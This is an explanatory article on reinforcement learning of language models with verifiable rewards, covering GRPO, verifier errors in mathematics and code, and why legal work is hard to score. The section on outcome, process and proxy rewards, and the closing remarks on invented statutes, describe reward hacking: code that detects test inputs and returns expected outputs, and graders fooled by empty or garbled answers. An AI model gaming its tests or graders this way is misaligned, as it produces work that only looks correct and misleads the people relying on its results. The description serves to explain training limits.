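# Why law yields few reliable training signals for reinforcement learning of language models

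## How a reward trains a language model, and what checks it in mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the program so that attempts like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the method late in training, after a model has learned to write by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded. In law, a computer can seldom check whether a contract clause, a piece of advice or an argument to a court is good, and experienced lawyers may disagree. How well a score can capture legal quality depends on the details of scoring, which are easiest to see in mathematics and programming, where scoring works.

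### From scores to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that sets how likely each output is for a given prompt. The same prompt can yield different outputs, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation.

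In each round of training, the software picks a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and has the policy answer it several times. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, gives each output a numerical reward. The software then adjusts the policy's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the tokens of high-scoring outputs become a little more probable and those of low-scoring outputs a little less. The model learns from these scores without being shown a correct solution, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns to reproduce answers that people have written. DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued in *DeepSeek-R1* that such imitation limits a model to the level of its human examples. Training on scores removes that limit but makes the result depend on the grader, because outputs that earn a high reward become more frequent whether or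 not they deserve it.

How large each adjustment is depends on the algorithm. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to score. GRPO does without the second model and compares each output with its siblings, the other outputs for the same prompt. It gives output i an "advantage":

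Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Every token of the output receives the same advantage. The full formula has two further terms, one that limits how far a single update can move the policy and another that penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G outputs are correct, so here it is √15/8, about 0.484. Each correct output gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. If all eight outputs receive the same score, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model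 learns nothing from that prompt. The formula gives these values for other splits of eight:

| Correct outputs out of 8 | Advantage of each correct output | Advantage of each wrong output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation strongly reinforces a lone success, which has led to some argument about the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it favours questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation in the last column also sets the strength of the whole group's update,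 so an evenly split group still produces the largest update. Of the two variants in their title, Dr. GRPO omits the division, while DAPO discards groups in which all outputs score the same.

Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward are common. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in about two-thirds of groups (0.95⁸ is 0.66). For 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of uninformative groups of eight at 44%. In any field where marks bunch together, a grader has to distinguish between several attempts by one model at the same task. If it gives eight competent essays the same seven out of ten, those marks contribute nothing to training, even if they are fair.

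### Three kinds of verifier

*Tulu 3* (2024), a project that trained open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The reward comes from a verifier, a program that decides by fixed rules whether an output is correct. The policy gets a fixed reward, 10 in this project, if the verifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise. The project used PPO, so RLVR does not require GRPO. Its 29,946 prompts came from two sets of mathematics problems and from instructions with constraints that a program can test. The gains were modest. On the set of grade-school word problems, the smaller model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the larger model's stayed at 93.5%.

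DeepSeek-AI achieved much larger gains with the same idea by training longer on harder problems. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved its accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. The developers had shown it no worked solutions at this stage. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a required format.

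**Final-answer matching** is the simplest kind of verifier. The prompt tells the model to put its answer in a marked place, such as a box, and a program extracts the answer and compares it with a reference answer prepared in advance. Better matchers also use hand-written equivalence rules, so that one half and 0.5 count as the same. Even these matchers do not check the reasoning that precedes the answer.

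Unit tests can check code that a model writes. A unit test is a short program that runs software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a sorting function that receives 3, 1, 2 must return 1, 2, 3. In SWE-bench, a widely used collection of programming tasks, each task comes from a fault that someone reported in an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. One set of hidden tests fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. A second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, which catches changes that break something else. The model's change counts as correct only if every test passes.

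*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle among the usual verifiers, and they are the strictest. The theorem and its proof must be written in a formal language, and the checker accepts a step only if it follows by the rules of logic from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. An accepted proof holds for every case the theorem covers, whereas a test suite checks only a handful of inputs. But the proof may be of the wrong theorem, if the formal statement does not express what its author meant. The same problem can arise when someone writes law as code.

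### Why trainers want such checks

Programs score the outputs mainly because there are too many for a panel of human experts to mark. DeepSeek-AI's run had 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, which makes about 5.3 million outputs. Even a program can be too slow. DeepSeek-AI said it had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because of long evaluation times, since a test suite may take minutes rather than a fraction of a second.

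A verifier is also repeatable. The same output should get the same verdict today and next month, so a rise in the average reward reflects a change in the policy and not in the grader's mood. (Tests fall short of this now and then. Some in the original SWE-bench failed only because of the operating system or the version of Python.)

A verifier marks a wrong number as wrong, however fluent and confident the prose around it. The usual alternative in reinforcement learning is a reward model, which learns from comparisons between outputs to predict which one people prefer, and fluent prose can sway it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, presents RLVR as a way to remove both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. DeepSeek-AI kept learned reward models out of its training on reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them. When the *Tulu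 3* team added a reward model's score to the verifier's, the results became noisier.

### How often the checks are wrong

In RLVR, a verifier can accept an incorrect output or reject a correct one. When it checks outputs by matching answers, the second error is much more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names only the first as a remaining failure of RLVR.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular matchers on answers from several mathematics collections. More than 99% of the answers the matchers accepted were correct, but on average they recognised only 86% of the correct answers. They missed obvious equivalences, such as "3 hours" for "180 minutes", and missed more of them when the models answering were stronger and the problems harder. *TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) collected some 226,000 answers that a standard matcher had marked wrong.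 Two language models both judged 38.5% of these to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of the disputed answers by hand and agreed with the language models on all but one, so the figure looks reliable. The matcher's most frequent problem was ordinary words in the answer.

Answers outside mathematics contain more words, which makes them harder to check with simple rules. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 60.3% of the reference answers to real mathematics examination questions were a single number or expression that such rules could check fairly easily. The share was 45.4% for a mixture of college subjects, with law among the largest. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which also covered many subjects, a rule-based matcher accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Gemini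 must have been wrong about some of them, but it is unlikely to have been wrong about most, so the matcher probably rejected many correct answers.

The tests used to check code can misjudge whether a program works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three software engineers reviewing each one to weed out unfair tests. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for at least 59.4% of the 138.

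Most of the flawed tests were too narrow. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, they required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, imported a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentioned that name, so a model that repaired the fault but gave its function another name failed. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for things the task description did not include. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.

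OpenAI audited tasks that models kept failing, and bad tests are one cause of failure, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 or so of the 500 tasks, about 16%, were flawed, even though experts had already reviewed the tests. OpenAI first recommended a newer collection, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the collection's 731 tasks were broken. In this audit, the engineers also found many tests with the opposite problem, which covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass.

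Both collections are used to evaluate models, but developers build rewards from the same kind of test. Such tests can make two kinds of mistake, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call false negatives (correct outputs rejected) and false positives (incorrect outputs accepted). How each affects a policy over a long training run is a separate topic.

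Mathematics and code differ from law in degree. Their verifiers make mistakes, and software can check some things in a legal document, such as whether a cited case exists. But checks in mathematics and code cover more of the task, and people can more easily agree when one has gone wrong. Anyone who reads the pylint task can see that the function's name is missing from it, while disputes over whether a legal argument deserved a higher mark usually take longer to settle.

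### Outcome, process and proxy

An outcome reward scores the final answer only. A process reward scores the steps that lead to it. *DeepSeekMath* tried both with GRPO. In the outcome version one score, given at the end, supplies the advantage of every token in the output. In the process version a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on, so that a sound opening and a blunder later in the same solution no longer have to share one number. Outcome rewards are far easier to get. Their weakness is that two errors which happen to cancel earn full marks. Researchers mostly accept this in mathematics because, as Su and colleagues note, nobody has a dependable way to assess single steps. (A proof checker is the exception, but it needs the proof in formal language.)

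The correct number in the box is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the quality one wants, which here is a sound solution. Passing the tests is likewise a proxy for working software. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it stands for. In code, a policy can learn to write programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected results without computing them. Huang and colleagues also got some language models used as graders to accept empty characters or garbled text as a correct answer. Reward hacking requires no intent to deceive, because if such outputs turn up by chance and score well, the update makes them more frequent.

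DeepSeek-AI treated this as the main limit of its method. It had no verifier for general requests, so it used reward models for them. It did so only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct.

### Legal terms

A statute is a written law passed by a legislature. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, court decisions are also a source of law. A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later courts, and it binds them if it comes from a higher court in the same system. The binding part is the holding, the court's ruling on the point of law that decided the case. Remarks the judge made in passing are not binding. Jurisdiction means the territory or legal system over which a legislature or court has authority, and also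 a court's power to hear a particular case. The same legal question can have opposite answers in two neighbouring jurisdictions.

A memorandum is a lawyer's written analysis of a legal question, usually for a colleague or a client. Suppose a tenant moved out two weeks early and the landlord kept her deposit. The memorandum states the question, sets out the statute on deposits and the precedents that interpret it, applies them to the tenant's facts, and concludes, perhaps, that she will probably get most of the money back. An outcome reward could score that conclusion if somebody knew the right answer. But the client is paying mostly for the analysis, and to score that, a grader would have to decide whether each holding supports the step that relies on it.

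## Why legal questions often lack an answer that can be checked

To score the memorandum on the tenant's deposit, a grader needs some idea of what a correct one would contain. Four problems can make scoring difficult. The law may leave the question open, the answer may depend on the place and date, a correct conclusion may rest on poor work, and often nobody learns how the advice turned out.

### Open texture

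In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a rule expressed in general words has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) lists toy cars, bicycles and a tank that serves as a war memorial among the doubtful cases. Hart called this property of legal terms open texture. Better drafting cannot remove it, because legislators cannot foresee every case and have formed no view on those they did not foresee. Hart thought that a judge has discretion in the penumbra and must make a choice that existing law does not dictate.

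If a trainer asks a model whether the ban covers electric scooters, and no court has ruled on the question, then on Hart's view neither "yes" nor "no" is correct yet. A reference answer of "yes" would be somebody's guess about a future ruling, and a verifier would mark every well-argued "no" as an error. The trainer could make "unsettled" the reference answer, but then an output's quality would depend on its arguments for each side, which a matching program cannot assess.

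The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have this kind of discretion. He held that law contains principles as well as rules, often citing *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. A young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. According to Dworkin, the judges were applying existing law. He thought that a judge in a hard case should look for the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light, and that there is almost always a single best one. He imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, who could find it.

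Dworkin thought a legal claim could be true even if competent lawyers still disagreed about it after learning all the facts, but he did not claim that ordinary lawyers could prove which answer was right. His view is little help to a grader, who needs someone to certify the answer. Two lawyers who both accept his theory may still weigh fit and morality differently, and neither can run a test that shows the other is wrong.

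The dispute affects how a trainer should interpret disagreement among lawyers. If Dworkin is right, some of the lawyers are mistaken, and the average of many opinions may be closer to the truth than any single one. If Hart is right, questions in the penumbra have no correct answer, and the average describes only what lawyers prefer.

Heydari and Leowald also draw on the philosopher John Horty, who treats precedents as rankings of reasons. In their example, a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The court has therefore ranked danger above recreation. A later court must then ban a motor scooter that poses the same danger and allow a child's tricycle. It may decide either way about an ambulance, because no court has weighed emergency use. As rulings accumulate, fewer questions remain open.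 The idea is attractive for training because a program could apply such a ranking. But somebody still has to decide which reason a ruling rested on and whether the new scooter is dangerous enough, and those decisions have open texture too.

### Place and date

An employment contract forbids an engineer from working for a competitor for a year after she leaves. Such clauses are void in California, with few exceptions, but Florida courts enforce reasonable ones. Telling her she can ignore the clause is good advice in California but risky in Florida. Sometimes an answer has to cover two legal systems, as when one country's sanctions prohibit a transaction that another's permit.

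A correct legal answer can also become wrong when the law changes. Under the *Chevron* rule, courts accepted a US federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024, and any reference answer that relied on the rule became wrong that day. Training a model on that answer afterwards would reward it for stating superseded law.

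This is the easiest of the four obstacles to deal with. Trainers can include the jurisdiction and date in each prompt and pay lawyers to keep the reference answers current, which isn't necessary for mathematics problems. Keeping them current is difficult because a ruling doesn't come with a list of the answers it changes. For example, someone has to notice that a decision about mopeds may change the answer to a question about scooters. Many new statutes also apply only to later events, so a prompt may need both the date of the events and the date of the question.

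### Poor work with a correct conclusion

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) used student answers to a German practice exam. In the exam's scenario, a city council banned feeding pigeons, although the ban was not on the meeting's agenda. A resident who kept feeding them received an order to stop and sued to have it annulled. Two students could both conclude that he will win, even if one notices the agenda problem and works out whether it makes the ban void, while the other misses it and argues only that the ban is unfair. A program that compares only conclusions would give them the same mark.

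A grader who compares the reasoning with a sample solution can wrongly penalize sound reasoning that differs from the sample. Al Zubaer and colleagues point out that different and equally coherent lines of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion.

German examiners grade the whole written solution. For *BenGER*, a collection of German legal tasks for testing language models, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) scored solutions on ten dimensions, only one of which is whether the result is correct. They found a few cases in which a model reached the right decision but applied the law to the facts badly.

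In practice, legal work can be correct but still poor for several reasons. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research software, mentions a defensible conclusion that omits a material issue, and a real authority that does not support the point it is cited for. An answer may also cite a relevant but weak authority, such as a passing remark by a court in another state, when a binding holding was available. Advice can be poor even when every legal statement in it is true, as when a lawyer correctly tells a client that a supplier owes her $900 but does not mention that her right to sue expires on Friday.

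Most law school exam answers do some things well and others badly, as a law professor observes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judgment Calls in Grading Law School Exams*. The grader has to decide how much to mark down an answer that misses one issue but handles another brilliantly, and nothing in the law determines the amount.

### Results that come late or never

Trainers often can't find out whether legal work succeeds by waiting to see what happens. For example, a contract clause might limit what a software supplier must pay if its product fails. A court will test that clause only if the product fails, the parties dispute the clause and neither backs down. For most clauses this never happens. When it does, the ruling may come years after the drafting, and by then the AI developer will probably have replaced the model that wrote the clause.

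Few disputes reach trial. In *The Vanishing Trial* (2004), Marc Galanter reported that trials resolved 11.5% of civil cases in US federal courts in 1962 and 1.8% in 2002. Judges dismissed or decided many of the others without a trial, and many settled. A settlement usually sets a payment without establishing who was right, and the parties often agree to keep its terms secret. The legal advice behind it usually stays secret too, because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality.

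A published result is also weak evidence about the quality of the work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, make this point about briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file with a court. A strong brief may lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one may win because the law clearly favours its side. GRPO's comparisons between outputs raise a further difficulty. A programmer can run one test suite on eight versions of a repair. A court decides a case once, after reading one brief from each side, and nobody finds out how the other seven versions would have done. (Court decisions can still serve as labels when the task is to predict the decision itself, though the labels have biases of their own.)

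### How much lawyers disagree

When neither the law nor later events supply an answer, a trainer can ask experts to mark the model's responses. One expert's mark is more trustworthy the more often other experts would give the same mark, and law teachers have measured this agreement for decades.

For Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, professors of contract law at 16 American schools each graded the same 80 answers to a one-hour essay question on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.58. Roughly, 58% of the variation in marks came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from the graders and from chance. The average of all 16 professors' marks was far more dependable, with a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula connects the two figures. If a single grader's marks have reliability r, the mean of k graders' marks has reliability

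R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.58 and k = 16, this gives 0.96. Two graders would reach 0.73 and three would reach 0.81. Klein and Hart regarded the professors' agreement as high, and it may be high enough for an examination that several people mark, but a training run produces far too many outputs to average several graders' marks for each one.

Some of the agreement may have had little to do with law. The professors' average marks correlated 0.56 with answer length and 0.63 with the average marks of two laypeople. Longer answers may have been better, and a layperson can recognise a clear argument, but both correlations suggest that graders can agree partly because they respond to the same surface features.

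Clemens Hufeld ran a similar experiment in Munich, reported in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("a different grade from every marker", 2024). It used 15 real answers to a beginners' examination in administrative law. The examination covered basic structures, and students sat it after about eight weeks of the subject. Each of 23 qualified graders marked ten of the answers, so every answer received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a sample solution and could mark as they usually did. German law examinations use a scale from 0 to 18, and 4 is a pass. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart, and only 42% of grades could be expected to fall within one point of the answer's mean. If the grades follow a bell curve, both numbers imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

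Nagl and colleagues had three people grade each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100, or 5.2 points on the German scale. They call this comparable to Hufeld's result, but the gap between the highest and lowest marks grows with the number of graders. If marks follow a bell curve, the gap averages about 3.5 standard deviations with 15 graders and only about 1.7 with three. A gap of 5.2 points among three graders therefore implies a standard deviation of about 3 points, well above Hufeld's. The average of the three marks had a reliability of 0.84. By the formula above, the reliability of a single grader's mark is about 0.64, close to what Klein and Hart found more than half a century earlier.

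Graders agree much more closely when someone tells them what to give points for. In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2026), 14 graders marked 16 answers to the pigeon examination. Eight had a scheme that assigned points to each part of the solution, and six had only a sample solution. The researchers concluded that grading with such a scheme is more objective. Al Zubaer and colleagues reused the data to test model graders, and calculated a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.911 between the instructor and the assistants who had the scheme. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. Al Zubaer and colleagues give no such figure for their 71 criminal law answers, which came from a take-home assignment and were about four times as long.

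The agreement of 0.911 is impressive, but the study's design helped raise it. Strecker and colleagues chose the 16 answers to cover as much of the grading scale as possible, and graders agree more easily on the order of answers that differ widely. The instructor had also written the sample solution and the grading scheme, so the figure measures how faithfully trained people can apply one lawyer's standard. Another instructor might have distributed the points differently.

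American bar examiners, who test candidates for admission to legal practice, work hard to grade to a common standard. Missouri's 22 graders meet for two and a half days to calibrate their marking and grade together, according to the examiners' trade magazine, The Bar Examiner (2018). The magazine's article *Regrading Essays and MPTs* reports that not every state has a second person read each essay.

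Reinforcement learning requires finer distinctions than these examinations do, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to be similar. Yang and colleagues came closest to reproducing this situation. They recruited 51 lawyers, used 30 tasks from commercial practice, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality. When a lawyer compared answers from two of the levels, their choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The lawyers generally saw different samples from each level, which probably caused some of the disagreement, so agreement on identical texts may be higher.

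Judges, whose decisions settle what the law requires in a case, also disagree. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical case files to 50 federal judges and asked what sentence each would impose. In one extortion case, the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag studied real asylum decisions. At the immigration court in Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. The two judges heard different applicants, but that is unlikely to account for so wide a gap.

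Both studies concern decisions in which judges have wide discretion. Federal judges in 1974 could choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum, and an asylum claim often depends on whether the judge believes the applicant. Judges would surely disagree less about the deadline for filing an appeal.

### Settled and contested questions

In *LegalBench2* (September 2026), Neel Guha argues that the usual tests of legal AI misdescribe much of what lawyers do. Most of these tests grade answers as correct or incorrect, on the assumption that experts agree on which they are. Guha argues that in much legal work, answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and experts may reasonably disagree about which is better. LegalBench2 therefore has several lawyers compare pairs of responses and ranks the responses by the lawyers' preferences. Its tasks come from areas such as litigation,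 business transactions, arbitration and legal aid.

The continuous quality Guha describes is no obstacle to training in itself, because a grader who can reliably rank eight memoranda gives GRPO more to work with than a verifier that passes all eight. Contested quality is the difficulty, because the ranking then depends on who is grading. Guha proposes separate leaderboards for individual lawyers, which would make sense if their differences are matters of legitimate taste. A trainer, however, has to choose whose taste to reward or how to combine several.

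Heydari and Leowald emphasise how much of the law is settled, citing areas such as deadlines, tax computations, eligibility rules and cross-references between statutes, where they see no room for competing interpretations. They concede that judges' moral and political views may shape the rules, but argue that those rules can still be definite enough to apply mechanically. They therefore propose translating rules into code that a program can check.

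Both views can be right, because they describe different samples of legal questions. Every day people pay taxes and meet deadlines under rules that nobody disputes. Lawyers spend a larger share of their time on the questions that are left, since a client has less reason to pay for an answer that anyone can look up. A single piece of work usually contains questions of both kinds:

| Task | Parts with a settled answer | Parts that call for judgment |
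|---|---|---|
| Find the last day to file a lawsuit | The date, once the starting event and the rule are known | Whether an informal letter counted as the starting event |
| Decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit | Age and income limits | Whether two people who share a flat are one household |
| Write a memorandum on a tenant's deposit | The text of the statute, and whether the cited cases exist | How far a precedent with different facts supports the tenant |
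| Redraft a clause in the client's favour | Whether required terms are present | How much the other side will accept |
| Write a brief | Filing date and page limit | Which argument to lead with, and how persuasive it is |

Heydari and Leowald's view fits most of the middle column, and Guha's fits the right-hand one. Hufeld's examination contained both kinds of question. A restaurant owner had lost her licence and wanted to challenge the decision. Students had to calculate whether she still had time to sue, which a program could check against a calendar. They also had to decide whether she was "reliable" under the licensing statute, and a program that could check the date would have no basis for marking that answer.

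## Exam answers and court decisions as rewards

Examiners have written answer keys for tens of thousands of multiple-choice law questions, and courts have decided millions of cases. Either source can supply reference answers for RLVR without lawyers having to grade the model's outputs. Several research groups have trained models this way, mostly on Chinese material.

### From a question to a reward

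JEC-QA, which many of these groups use, contains 26,365 questions from Chinese judicial examinations, each with four options. The prompt contains the question and the options, and a final-answer matcher gives 1 if the letters in the output match the key exactly and 0 otherwise. Some questions have several correct options, and an output of A and C scores 0 if the key is A, C and D.

A court decision takes more preparation than an exam answer, because someone has to separate the facts of the case, which go into the prompt, from the result, which becomes the reference answer. For an appeal, the result can be a single word, "accepted" or "rejected". For a Chinese criminal case, it usually has three parts: the articles of law that apply, the charge and the prison term. The reward combines a score for each part.

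### What a guess earns

A policy that knows no law still earns rewards on such questions. The table shows what happens when it picks at random:

| Form of the answer | Average reward of a guess | Groups of eight guesses with both right and wrong answers | Lucky guesses among right answers, at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.50 | 99% | 43% |
| One of four options | 0.25 | 90% | 14% |
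| Any combination of four options | 0.07 | 42% | 3% |

The last column assumes that the policy works out the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. With n possible answers, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/n. On yes/no questions, an accuracy of 70% therefore means that the policy worked out only 40% of the answers and guessed another 30% correctly.

GRPO learns from any group in which the rewards differ, whatever the cause. When a policy guesses eight times at a four-option question, it will typically be right twice. Those two outputs each get an advantage of +1.73, although their reasoning is no better than that of the other six. Over many questions, these random updates mostly cancel out, so they slow training more than they misdirect it. They stop cancelling out if one option is correct more often than the others, because the policy can then get more reward by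 favouring that option without reading the question.

### Exam questions and a grader for the reasoning

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first had it imitate about 17,000 worked solutions, most of which they obtained from DeepSeek-R1, and then ran GRPO on 8,000 exam questions with this reward:

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

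The accuracy and format scores are each 0 or 1. A model grader reads the reasoning and scores its legal validity as 0, 1 or 2. The grader's instructions are to check whether the reasoning applies a legal rule to the facts, covers every option, cites statutes properly and agrees with the reference answer.

With these weights, a correct answer in the right format earns 1.0 even if the reasoning is worthless, and a wrong one with the best possible reasoning earns 0.3. But the third term can have a large effect despite its small weight. Suppose four outputs all have the right answer and format, and the grader gives one of them a 2 and the others a 1, for rewards of 1.2 and 1.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this small gap produces advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if one output had been right and three wrong. On questions the policy always gets right, the grader alone determines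 what the policy learns. That grader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model the policy started from, and it answered only 29.9% of the 800 held-out exam questions correctly.

On those 800 questions, imitation alone raised accuracy to 33.3%, reinforcement learning alone to 35.6%, and the two together to 39.5%. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 53.8% on questions with one correct option and from 14.2% to 23.2% on questions that could have several. If the models guessed blindly whenever they did not know, the share of questions they worked out rose from about 24% to 38% for the first type and from about 8% to 18% for the second. The models therefore did improve, at least in the skill that the examination measures.

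The legal validity term also made accuracy rise faster and end higher. But it was meant to improve the reasoning, and Cai, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the reasoning step by step.

### Exam questions without the options

The simplest way to stop rewarding guesses is to delete the wrong options and ask for the answer in words. Su and colleagues did this with 638,000 college-level exam questions from at least 48 subjects. Law supplied 9.2% of the test questions that they could assign to a subject. The questions became hard: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model ten times the size of the one they trained, answered 22.6% correctly, which is less than a random guesser scores with four options. (A question that asks which of four statements is false cannot be converted like this.)

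A matching program struggles with answers in words, so they replaced it with a model grader. It receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the output, and replies 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not. The researchers also tried a "soft" reward based on the probabilities that the grader assigns to its two possible replies:

r = p(1) / (p(0) + p(1))

If the grader assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "0", the reward is 0.75. Two outputs that would both fail a yes-or-no check can then get different rewards, so fewer groups are useless for training.

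The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 15.0% before training, 24.2% after training with exact matching, and 31.2% after training with soft rewards. In a separate run with more data, increasing the number of questions from 20,000 to 100,000 lowered the score from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching but raised it from 30.8% to 35.0% with the model grader's rewards. Su and colleagues group their main results by broad fields such as social sciences, so the gain in law alone may have been larger or smaller.

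The grader also needed training. When an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model supplied the soft rewards, the policy reached 10.9%, lower than before training. The successful grader was the same size but had been trained on 160,000 verdicts from the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model agreed closely with GPT-4o about which answers were correct (kappa above 0.87), and both agreed strongly with people on a sample of 500.

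This agreement depends on the reference answer. Su and colleagues argue that grading without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in an output, while a grader with a reference only has to compare two answers. Their expert-written references for college subjects averaged about four words and answered questions with an objective answer. A reference such as "three years from the breach" works well. For the memorandum on the tenant's deposit, a reference of similar length might be "she will probably recover it". Any memorandum whose last line said so would earn the full reward, because the grader does not receive the analysis. A longer reference could describe the analysis, but the longest references for which Su and colleagues tested agreement were 30 to 50 words, and those were for school mathematics.

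### Rewards for reasoning that helps

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LEGAL∆*, reward reasoning by how much it changes the policy's own confidence. The software measures how strongly the policy favours its answer given the question alone, and again given the question and the reasoning. The difference, ΔQ, is what they call information gain. (It is a difference between average logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The reward is

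R = format + correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Reasoning that changes nothing has a ΔQ of 0 and earns half of the correctness reward. A ΔQ of 5 earns 73% of it and a ΔQ of −5 earns 27%. If the correctness score is zero, confidence adds nothing. The formula thus favours reasoning that leads the policy to its answer over text that merely decorates an answer it already preferred.

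The training data combined JEC-QA with CAIL2018, a large collection of Chinese criminal cases. After supervised training on 450 worked examples, the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 67.6 on five legal tasks. GRPO with a plain correctness reward raised the average to 70.5, and information gain raised it to 73.5. Almost three quarters of that second gain came from one task, predicting prison terms, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 67.1%. On a separate set of legal examinations, the fully trained model scored only 1.9 points higher than the original on average.

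ΔQ measures how persuasive a text is to the policy, so an invented statute that points to the right answer could raise it as much as a real one. Dai and colleagues also showed the reasoning to a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and found that it made the correct answer more predictable. The effect is therefore not limited to one model, but an invented statute might sway the larger model too. *RLPR* (2025) applies a similar idea outside law, using the probability of the reference answer itself as the reward.

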